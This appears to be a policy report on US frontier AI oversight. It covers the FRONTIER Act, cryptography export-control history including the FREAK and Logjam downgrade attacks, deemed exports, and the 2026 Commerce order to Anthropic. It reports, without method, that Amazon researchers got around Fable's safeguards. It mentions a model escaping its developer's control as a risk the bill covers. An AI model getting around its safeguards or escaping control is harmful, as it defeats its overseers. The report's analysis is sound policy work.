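The framework apparently leaves out open-source and open-weight models, which spares their developers the paperwork. According to Nolan, some of these developers think exclusion could be worse than inclusion, because cautious customers may come to prefer closed models that they regard as "government-approved". AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues more generally that licensing tends to protect incumbents from competition, while standards that grow out of practice are messier but adapt faster. Defenders of open models also cite foreign competition. *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance*, a newsletter essay on the June order, predicts that an export ban on any model's parameters, open or closed, will do the United States lasting harm. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) contends that fear of open-source AI is causing the United States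 to lose ground to China.

These critics have cryptography controls in mind. AI Brief's *TechCrunch compares Mythos export controls to the Crypto Wars* (2026) summarises an article that compared the Anthropic order to the fight over PGP, an encryption program from the early 1990s, and argued that governments have struggled to contain dual-use software by restricting its distribution. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that the Commerce rules cover separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, but officials have now applied them to a service that anyone can use at any time.

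The parallel is limited, however, because PGP's users had their own copies of the program, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable off. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes the encryption dispute as one of the few times a modern state failed to lock down a technology, and expects states to have the means to succeed this time. The cryptography precedent is therefore more useful to open-weight developers than to Anthropic or OpenAI.

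### Public, civilian and binding review

*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on three gaps in the law: no federal statute governs how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems, no independent auditors verify their safety claims, and no agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong. A voluntary scheme fills none of these gaps. Trahan also objects to putting the work under the NSA. In a statement quoted in Nolan's newsletter, she says AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

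Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, compares the framework to a rulebook meant to stop technology companies from endangering the public, and argues that it cannot work if only the companies have read it. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Publishing the rules would let outside researchers check whether the tests measure the right things, and making them legally binding would bring in developers that decline a voluntary review.

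Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, turned this position into a bill with four co-sponsors from both parties. They took it from a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

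The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would regulate companies more than individual models. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and sort them by their finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. It would also have to comply with the framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. The developer could pay for the audit, but neither it nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other.

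For "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, the bill adds independent verification organisations. Licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, they would assess whether a developer's precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to fall short, unless it had reported the problem, recommended a sufficient remedy and been ignored. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, praises the bill in a collection of reactions from Capitol Releases. He argues that, unlike fixed rules, competing verifiers who answer for real outcomes can keep up with the technology.

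The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. This definition is much broader than the cyber threshold in the June order. But it excludes information already available in similar form from a source other than an AI model, so reviewers would have to ask what a model adds to what people can find through a search engine or in a library.

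Ball, who calls the June order licensing, likes this approach. He had already proposed certified private auditors, and described the discussion draft as very close to his idea. (He is affiliated with Fathom, and disclosed in June that he would join OpenAI.) He prefers to regulate the company because a laboratory produces many models, may soon update them daily, and uses some internally long before launch. He concedes that such auditors might check only whether a company has kept promises it wrote for itself. The bill partly addresses this weakness by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

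Another weakness of the bill follows from Ball's own point that a capability which takes enormous computing power today will take far less within 18 months. Section 3 lets the Under Secretary raise the computing and financial thresholds but not lower them, so a model with dangerous abilities that took little computing power to train could fall outside the law. The bill would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, and developers at least a year to publish their frameworks, whereas officials had to design the June scheme in 60 days.

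The sponsors also present the bill as good for business. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), they promise one national standard in place of a patchwork of state laws, and Representative Scott Franklin stresses that the standard would not apply to start-ups. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a stricter bill, which would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

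A more modest proposal would repair the existing scheme. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu would bring in federally funded research and development centres, non-government laboratories that work under long-term government contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use.

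Under Liu's other reform, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, so that a water company or a bank could see whether it qualifies for early access. The agencies would lose little secrecy, because the criteria reveal nothing about the benchmark. The case for the research centres is less complete. They would be independent of the AI companies, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them and already has contracts with them. A centre in that position might find a technical error more readily than it would challenge the NSA's priorities.

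Advocates of public review draw more on auditing and FedRAMP than on the three earlier regimes. Of the three, deemed-export licensing has the procedures closest to what they want, with written rules, deadlines, reasons for refusal and appeals. Journal review offers a precedent for using experts from outside government. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) finds some of the necessary structure in the June order, which rejects mandatory licensing but creates arrangements that a mandatory system could use.

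### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement depends on how reviews work in practice, which the older regimes can help settle. They can help show, for example, whether control works when others can build the same thing. A month's head start protects a hospital only if attackers cannot get a comparable model during that month. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, but that the United States could still regulate it better at home without stifling competition. If they are right, the cryptography parallel is an argument against restricting distribution but not against audits.

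In its June order to Anthropic, Commerce tried to separate Americans from foreigners on a service that had no way to distinguish them. A trusted partner with foreign staff would have the same problem on a smaller scale. Trahan's bill depends less on whether nationality is a usable filter, because it focuses on how a developer manages its risks.

All the proposals, whether they rely on the NSA's benchmark, the bill's verifiers or Liu's research centres, assume that reviewers can recognise danger before anyone has misused a model. If nobody can do this reliably, moving the review to a civilian agency would make mistakes easier to see but no less common. Review may also harm research beyond delaying it. A company that could accept a 30-day wait might still drop a project because it doubts it could ever release the results.

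People also disagree about who would influence the reviewer. Thierer fears politicians, small developers fear their large competitors, and Trahan fears an unaccountable security apparatus. Each remedy creates another way to influence the reviewer, such as a developer paying its own auditor.

The administration's case depends most on whether developers' consent is voluntary, because consent separates its scheme from the licensing that the order disclaims. Anthropic's experience in June suggests that a company cannot safely act against the government's wishes. But the framework did not exist then, and the company was already on bad terms with the government. A better test would be a case in which a developer in good standing with the White House declined to give access and released its model anyway.

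## Can a government hold back what others can build? The cryptography export controls

For about fifty years the United States used export controls to hold back the spread of encryption. Officials could stop American companies from selling ciphers abroad but had no power over programmers in Germany or Israel who wrote their own. Even so, the controls held up for much longer than one might expect. They also damaged American websites, though this damage became known only in 2015, long after most of the rules had gone.

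### Munitions, licences and the 40-bit exception

Under American export law, the State Department licensed military goods on the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department licensed dual-use goods on the Commerce Control List. All encryption was on the Munitions List until 1983, and strong encryption for keeping messages secret stayed there until 1996.

Companies cared a great deal which list a product was on. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), Commerce at the time had 120 days to decide, could refuse only on specific grounds, and had to consider whether foreigners could already get something substantially equivalent. The State Department had no deadline, could refuse an export simply as contrary to the national interest, and could ignore foreign availability. Diffie and Landau point out in *The Export of Cryptography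 in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005) that the munitions law made no allowance for whether a refusal would keep the buyer from getting similar equipment.

A munitions licence normally covered one product and one named customer. That suited the sale of a radio to a foreign army, but software companies sold through layers of resellers and often did not know who the final buyer was. Getting a licence also took weeks or months, longer than many businesses allowed for buying even a major system.

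Officials made exceptions for banks, which could buy encryption of any strength for money transfers, and for foreign branches of American companies, which could generally get licences for strong products for their own use. The controls were therefore aimed mainly at strong encryption in ordinary products that anybody could buy.

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, struck a deal on mass-market programs. A program could move to the Commerce list if it used RSA's RC2 or RC4 cipher with a key of no more than 40 bits and users could not alter the encryption. To check, the State Department sent the applicant a key and test data to encrypt with its product, and a correct result qualified the product automatically. The department published the detailed conditions in its newsletter and could change them without inviting public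 comment. Exporters had little say in the standard but could read it, whereas most AI developers cannot read the August framework.

### What a longer key buys

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try the keys one by one. DES, the cipher the US government adopted as a standard in 1977, has 56-bit keys, 16 bits longer than the export limit, so it has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possible keys as a cipher at that limit.

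The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than a year and under $250,000 building a machine to search for DES keys. In a public contest in July 1998, the machine found the correct key after 56 hours. Clayton, a Cambridge computer scientist who recorded the results of such contests, gives the machine's average speed as 88.804 billion keys a second. Dividing the number of possible keys by that speed gives the time for a complete search, and on average a searcher finds the key halfway through.

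| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Average time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | 12.4 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| 56 bits | About 72,000 trillion | 9.4 days | 4.7 days |
| 64 bits | About 18 million trillion | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 128 bits | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

The contest result is consistent with these figures. The machine had tried 24.8 per cent of the keys when it succeeded, and 24.8 per cent of 9.4 days is about 56 hours. Its chips worked only on DES, so it could not have attacked RC4, but the first row shows that a 40-bit key gives little protection against purpose-built hardware.

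Nobody needed special hardware to break a 40-bit key, however. In July 1995 a programmer posted a recorded session encrypted by the exportable 40-bit version of Netscape's web browser and challenged others to decrypt it. A researcher at INRIA, a French computer science institute, ran a search on 112 ordinary machines and found the key after eight days, having tried a little over half the possibilities. Another team had found it two hours earlier. Netscape replied that this was only one message and that the next would take just as much work. It also said the computing would cost at least $10,000, but a student then showed how to do it for $584.

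Netscape had a point, since nobody was going to decrypt shopping orders in bulk at eight days per message. But a 40-bit key did not protect a message that somebody particularly wanted to read.

Diffie and Landau write that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. The INRIA search suggests it would have taken a good deal longer, since it kept 112 machines busy for eight days, which is almost two and a half years of work for one machine. Their more important point is about bulk interception. An agency that taps a cable has a fraction of a second to decide whether each message is worth recording. It can pick out encrypted messages as interesting if few people use encryption, but if many do, even with weak keys, it can no longer sort the traffic and its disks fill up. The NSA therefore benefited from slowing the general use of encryption, even where it could have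 broken any particular key.

### How well the controls held

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote PGP, a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon reached users abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, so anybody overseas could buy the book, scan it and have a working program. The government did not try to stop the publication. By the mid-1990s, a foreign spy or criminal with modest technical skill could get encryption that nobody could break by trying every possible key.

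Foreign companies were also selling encryption products. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products in 29 countries at the end of 1997. At least 167 of them used ciphers with longer keys than DES. The team at George Washington University judged that foreign and American products were, on average, comparable in quality.

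Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, helped pay for the survey, and the team gathered most of its new data from company websites. The products existed, but listing them doesn't show how many people used them. According to Hoffman and colleagues' summary, a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA three years earlier had found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products might be weaker than their labels indicated. The two agencies also conceded that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving their security features.

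Product counts are also a poor guide. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, by Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, repeated the count 17 years later and found 546 products from outside the United States. That was fewer than in 1999, and hardly any were the same products. Some foreign makers may have had little reason to continue once American companies could compete freely, though a difference in how the two teams searched could also explain part of the fall.

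The history of the German company Brokat is better evidence that customers went elsewhere. Brokat sold internet banking software with stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. According to a presidential advisory panel whose 1998 findings Hoffman and colleagues reprint, Brokat grew in four years from almost nothing to 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, but the banks that came for it bought everything else from Brokat as well.

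The National Research Council had found very few foreign companies selling ordinary office software with encryption built in. That is compatible with the long list of 1999 because a small team can write a good encryption program. Building encryption into an operating system or word processor that millions of people already use takes a large software company, and most of those companies were American.

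Building on this, Diffie and Landau, both critics of the controls, conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Both worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from looser rules, which makes their conclusion somewhat more credible. They attribute the success to commercial pressures. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and had to design security into a product from the start. Making a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else would have cost more and made it clear to foreign customers that they were getting the worse one. Companies therefore tended to sell the weak version everywhere.

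This effect at home was deliberate. US law did not limit the encryption that Americans could use, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the Clinton administration used export rules to influence what companies offered them. The policy slowed the adoption of encryption among the foreigners the NSA wanted to listen to, partly by slowing it among Americans.

It is harder to judge how much of the delay the controls caused. Diffie and Landau write that even in 2000 only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications had any encryption. They blame this partly on technical difficulty and partly on encryption bringing little benefit until nearly everyone has it, so some of the delay would have happened without the controls. The agencies have also never published what they learned from messages that would otherwise have been unreadable, so outsiders can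 see the policy's drawbacks much better than its benefits.

### From licences to notification

In the study Congress had requested, the National Research Council recommended that policy promote the widespread use of cryptography and that companies be able to export DES products easily. It proposed relaxing the controls step by step rather than abolishing them. Critics of the controls had expected little from a panel full of former officials, on which 13 of the 16 members had security clearances.

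The administration relaxed the controls slowly. At the end of 1996 it transferred most encryption licensing from the State Department to Commerce, but the staff moved too, and exporters suspected that little would change. During 1997 and 1998 it let companies export DES products if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let a third party obtain users' keys. The idea was a successor to the Clipper chip, a failed government standard. In September 1998 the administration allowed freer export of 56-bit products. By then the EFF's machine had broken DES, and customers around the world wanted 128-bit products.

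American officials also tried to limit the supply of encryption from other countries. In 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to lift controls on mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied that members would control anything stronger. Then reports about ECHELON, a surveillance network run by the United States and its English-speaking allies, led many Europeans to suspect that the Americans were spying on their companies. European governments that had been divided over encryption now agreed that they needed it.

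At home, a bill to loosen the controls had passed five House committees by 1999, and Daniel Bernstein was challenging the rules in court as a limit on speech. On 16 September that year, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the regulations itself. In Diffie and Landau's view, the administration gave in on the substance but kept the power to write the rules.

The rules of 14 January 2000 largely stopped sorting products by key length. Retail products, those sold widely without customisation, needed a single technical review, and a company could ship them if it heard nothing for 30 days. Programmers could post open-source code online if they notified the government. Officials kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment for large communications networks, the main targets of American interception. In June the European Union ended controls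 on trade in encryption among its members and close partners, and on 17 July the United States dropped its licence requirement for exports to the same countries.

Foreign competition was only part of the reason for the change. The internet had created a huge demand for secure payments. The armed forces wanted to buy commercial software with good security, but companies had little reason to make it while they could not export it. And open-source software, written by loose groups of programmers across many countries, had no single manufacturer for officials to license. If an open-source operating system left the United States without encryption, foreigners could add it themselves. The Commerce Department acknowledged in 2001 that a growing number of countries could produce highly sophisticated encryption.

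### The 30-day review that remains

Companies that export encryption still face a review, which includes a 30-day wait for some products. BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out License Exception ENC, which lets companies export encryption without an individual licence. For most ordinary products, the company classifies the product itself, ships it without waiting and reports to BIS afterwards. BIS ended the waiting period for most mass-market products in 2010.

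The wait still applies to more sensitive items, such as high-capacity network equipment, tools for breaking into networks, non-standard ciphers and products customised for governments. The company submits a technical questionnaire and may export if BIS has not objected within 30 days of registering a complete request. Officials can pause the 30-day period while they seek more information, and can suspend the company's use of the exception if the company doesn't answer. A coordinator at Fort Meade in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters, reviews every request and report. Companies can send most of these items to customers in a list of allied countries as soon as they have filed the request. The exception does not apply to the most heavily embargoed countries.

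The encryption review resembles the 30-day window for AI models mostly in the number. For the encryption products concerned, 30 days is a compulsory minimum wait, after which the exporter may proceed if officials have not responded. Under the executive order, as published in the Federal Register, 30 days is the maximum length of a voluntary loan, and the developer needs no permission at the end of it. BIS studies a description of the product, whereas the AI agencies can use the model itself. BIS also publishes its thresholds, including the 250 megabits per second at which some network equipment becomes sensitive, while the NSA's threshold for AI is secret. Customers in allied countries can get encryption products during the review, but an allied government has to wait its turn for an AI model.

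BIS also requires a company to file again if it changes how a product encrypts, but not if it only patches or renames the product. The order has no rule on when a revised AI model counts as a new one, although developers revise their models often.

The encryption wait is what remained of an older policy after the government gave up trying to block most exports, while the AI window is the first formal step in a new policy.

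### Weak keys left behind

Engineers in the 1990s built weak "export-grade" modes into the protocol that protects web traffic to comply with the export rules. After the rules changed, browsers and servers used strong encryption by default, but many operators never turned off the weak modes.

On 3 March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that exploits export-grade encryption. The attacker intercepts the browser's opening message to a website and changes it to request export-grade encryption. The server responds with a weak key, which a bug makes the browser accept. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or change the traffic. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust would accept export-grade encryption. The figure was 26.3 per cent for all secure servers and 9.6 per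 cent for those at the million most popular domains. A week later the sites still at risk included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Logjam, announced two months later, needed no bug in the browser. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that the server signed its reply without stating which strength of encryption it had chosen, so an attacker could pass off weak settings as strong ones. The export rules limited the weak mode to prime numbers of at most 512 bits, and 82 per cent of vulnerable servers used the same prime. After a week of one-time calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Logjam affected 8.4 per cent of the top million secure sites and 3.4 per cent of all secure servers with trusted certificates.

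These are percentages of servers that were open to attack, not of connections that were attacked. Operators responded quickly. In later scans by Durumeric and colleagues, the FREAK figure for trusted servers fell from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent, and Threatpost afterwards put support for the weak mode behind Logjam at about 1 per cent. Even so, a policy meant to keep foreigners' messages readable had left American government websites exposed 15 years after officials abandoned it. By then the weak modes were on millions of separate machines, and each operator had to remove them. A developer that hosts an AI model can change it for every user at once, so it could much more easily remove a weakness that a reviewer had insisted on.

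### How far the comparison carries to AI

One programmer wrote PGP, whereas building a frontier model requires a company with a great deal of money and hardware. Far fewer people can build a substitute for such a model than could write a cipher in 1995, which makes control more practical. But this advantage will shrink if Ball is right about how fast the computing needed for a given capability falls.

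Secrecy also works better for models than for cryptography. Academics had published the important ideas in cryptography, and a good cipher stays strong when everybody knows how it works. A paper on how a developer trained a model does not give the reader the model. To get the model, a rival needs its parameters, which the developers of closed models keep on guarded computers, so the control depends heavily on how secure those computers are.

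A developer that hosts its model can also withdraw it, which encryption vendors could not do with their products, and foreign customers know this. Since Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos in June, a bank in Frankfurt has had a reason to prefer a model it can run on its own computers, much as German banks once had a reason to choose Brokat.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai offer such models, and an American review cannot recall them, just as the grand jury in San Jose could not recall PGP. If one of these models is as good at finding software flaws as a covered American model, holding back the American one does not protect anyone from attackers who use the Chinese one. A small water company that is not a trusted partner then goes without better protection because somebody else might misuse it, much as the owner of a 40-bit browser did in 1995. The law required Commerce officials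 in the 1990s to consider foreign availability, but the 2026 order contains no such requirement.

Foreign models weaken an export ban much more than they weaken a short head start for defenders. The NSA wanted to delay encryption for as long as it could, so even slow foreign progress eventually defeated that aim. Early access works if rivals are behind by at least the time defenders need to make repairs. Suppose that an American model passes the NSA's threshold in March and an equally capable open-weight model appears in September. By then an export ban on the American model would be nearly useless, but defenders who had it in March would have had six months to find and repair their weak points. If the open-weight model appeared in April, they would have had one month, and many utilities could not test and install repairs that fast.

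Two measurements would do much to settle the question for AI. One is the lag between the first closed model to pass the NSA's threshold and the first downloadable model to do so. The other is the time defenders take to repair the flaws they find with early access. If repairs regularly take longer than the lag, early access is too short to do much good, and keeping the model from other defenders is hard to justify. The NSA has the benchmark and CAISI already tests Chinese open-weight models, so together they could measure the lag and publish it in months without revealing any test questions. The order's clearinghouse could collect the repair times.

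## Can access be limited by nationality? Deemed exports and the 2026 order to Anthropic

Under the deemed-export rule, a company that needs a licence to send a technical drawing to Iran also needs one to show it to an Iranian engineer in Ohio. The rule uses a person's nationality to predict where the knowledge will end up. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same idea to an AI service with a very large number of anonymous users, and Anthropic complied by switching the service off for everyone.

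### How the rule works

An employer or university first checks whether the rule covers what it plans to share. The rule covers source code and "technology", which in export law means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The design drawings for a controlled infrared camera count as technology, but the camera itself doesn't. The rules don't cover published information.

The next question is whether anyone will actually learn the technology. Technology is "released" when a foreign person learns it by inspecting an item, or receives it in writing or conversation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because neither has to reveal how the item works.

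American citizens and lawful permanent residents can receive the technology freely. For anyone else, the employer needs a licence if it would need one to export the same information to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. Someone born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian.

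A Chinese doctoral student who joins an American laboratory can generally run experiments with its controlled infrared camera. For most items, BIS counts information as "use" technology only if it covers operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing together, and a lesson in operating the camera covers only the first. If the laboratory then asked the student to look after the camera, giving them a confidential service manual from the manufacturer that covers all six would be a release. The laboratory would first have to look up that technology on the Commerce Control List and, if the entry requires a licence for China, either apply and wait or give the job to someone else. A Canadian student might be able to read the manual without that wait.

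The student's own results would normally be exempt under the fundamental research exclusion, the rule that research meant for open publication is generally outside US export controls. The exclusion is based on National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in September 1985. Officials had worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American campuses, but a National Academy of Sciences panel found in 1982 that open scientific communication accounted for little of the technology the Soviets were getting. The directive left fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and made classification the way to control it where national security required.

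The exclusion covers what the research produces, not everything the researchers use, so the manufacturer's manual stays controlled. Researchers can also lose the exclusion by accepting a sponsor's restrictions on publication.

### What auditors found

In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that Commerce had approved 822 deemed-export applications in the previous fiscal year and rejected three. The approval rate makes the process look more lenient than it was, because employers seldom apply for someone they expect officials to refuse, and Commerce attached security conditions to almost all the licences. But enforcement was weak, because Commerce staff did not regularly visit employers to check whether they were following the conditions. Officials also searched visa applications for people who might need a licence and chose 160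 cases to investigate, but had no good way to track the outcomes.

The department's inspector general concluded in 2004 that the controls might not stop sensitive technology from reaching foreign nationals. The office proposed judging nationality by country of birth instead of latest citizenship, and treating any one of the six "use" activities as enough to trigger the controls. Under those changes the student might have needed a licence just to learn to run the camera, and an engineer who left Iran as a baby would have counted as Iranian for life. Companies and universities objected, and BIS dropped both ideas in 2006. The same year GAO urged the Commerce and State Departments to assess how controlled information might leak from universities. Universities had told GAO that they did mostly fundamental research.

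BIS then asked a Deemed Export Advisory Committee, chaired by the former Lockheed Martin chief Norman Augustine, to review the whole rule. The committee reported in December 2007 that the rule no longer served its purpose. It wanted the government to control fewer technologies more tightly, and to judge a person's likely loyalties by past residence and conduct as well as by birth and citizenship. GAO was still calling for improvements in 2011. From February that year, employers had to certify on the immigration form used to sponsor many skilled workers whether the worker would need a deemed-export licence.

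Nobody knows how much controlled technology passes to foreign nationals without a licence, because an employer who never applies leaves no record at Commerce. The approval figures therefore measure how officials treat employers who apply, and provide very little information about the rest.

The best-known criminal case in this area is that of John Reece Roth, an American plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee. He worked on an Air Force project to control the flight of drones with electrically charged gas. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to controlled data and carried some of it on a trip to China, although a university export official had warned him. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he went to prison on a four-year sentence. Prosecutors used the munitions law, which, like the Commerce rule, treats disclosure to a foreigner inside the United States as an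 export.

The deemed-export rule could be applied in Roth's case because the project produced an identifiable body of data, only a few people had access to it, and the professor who shared it knew which countries his students came from. A company that serves a model over the internet usually knows much less about its users.

### Nearly three weeks in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

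On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got around some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

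*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any "foreign person" wherever located. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order took effect at once and covered the company's foreign employees, so some of the people best placed to fix the problem could no longer use the model.

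Anthropic engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. His second letter to Anthropic, sent on 26 June and quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, stayed under export control.

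Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company had first agreed to security commitments. Those Anthropic lists include earlier access for government testers to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for government research. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

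### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so the government's case has to be pieced together from interviews and social media posts. An administration official told Axios on the day of the order that the reported bypass had raised national security fears and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks wrote that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another official called the controls "a last resort"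 (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the software flaws it had exposed minor and already known. The company argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that the standard behind the order would therefore stop every developer from releasing anything new. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix a problem.

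On the technical question, the public evidence favours Anthropic. The company later ran tests and found that several weaker models, including one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same flaws, though it had a great deal of money at stake. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which she got from Anthropic, and told Axios that officials' reaction was "way out of line" with its findings. The government has published no technical evidence for its position, although officials may have had some they could not share.

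Neither side has released a record of the calls to show who refused what. Anthropic could be right about the flaws and still have handled Friday badly, since a developer can fail to take seriously a warning that turns out to be overblown.

Only one reported reason for the order concerned nationality. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this in its talks about the bypass and the export controls. The company already barred use from within China.

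The other reasons apply equally to Americans. If a bypass makes Fable usable as a weapon, a criminal in Texas can use it as well as one in Minsk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted the model off the market for everybody and chose export law because it knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. Officials asked the company to take both models down before they mentioned foreigners, which supports the first claim. It is harder to tell whether they foresaw that the letter would lead to a shutdown, though they had already spent hours asking for one.

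### Two legal grounds, and why they were new

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly used is-informed letters to require licences for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often as a first step towards a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in its breadth, since it named no buyer and covered every foreign national.

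The letter relied partly on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had put some models' parameters on the control list, but the government never enforced that rule, and BIS formally deleted the entry in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Information counts as technology because it helps somebody develop, produce or use another controlled item, but Lutnick did not name one.

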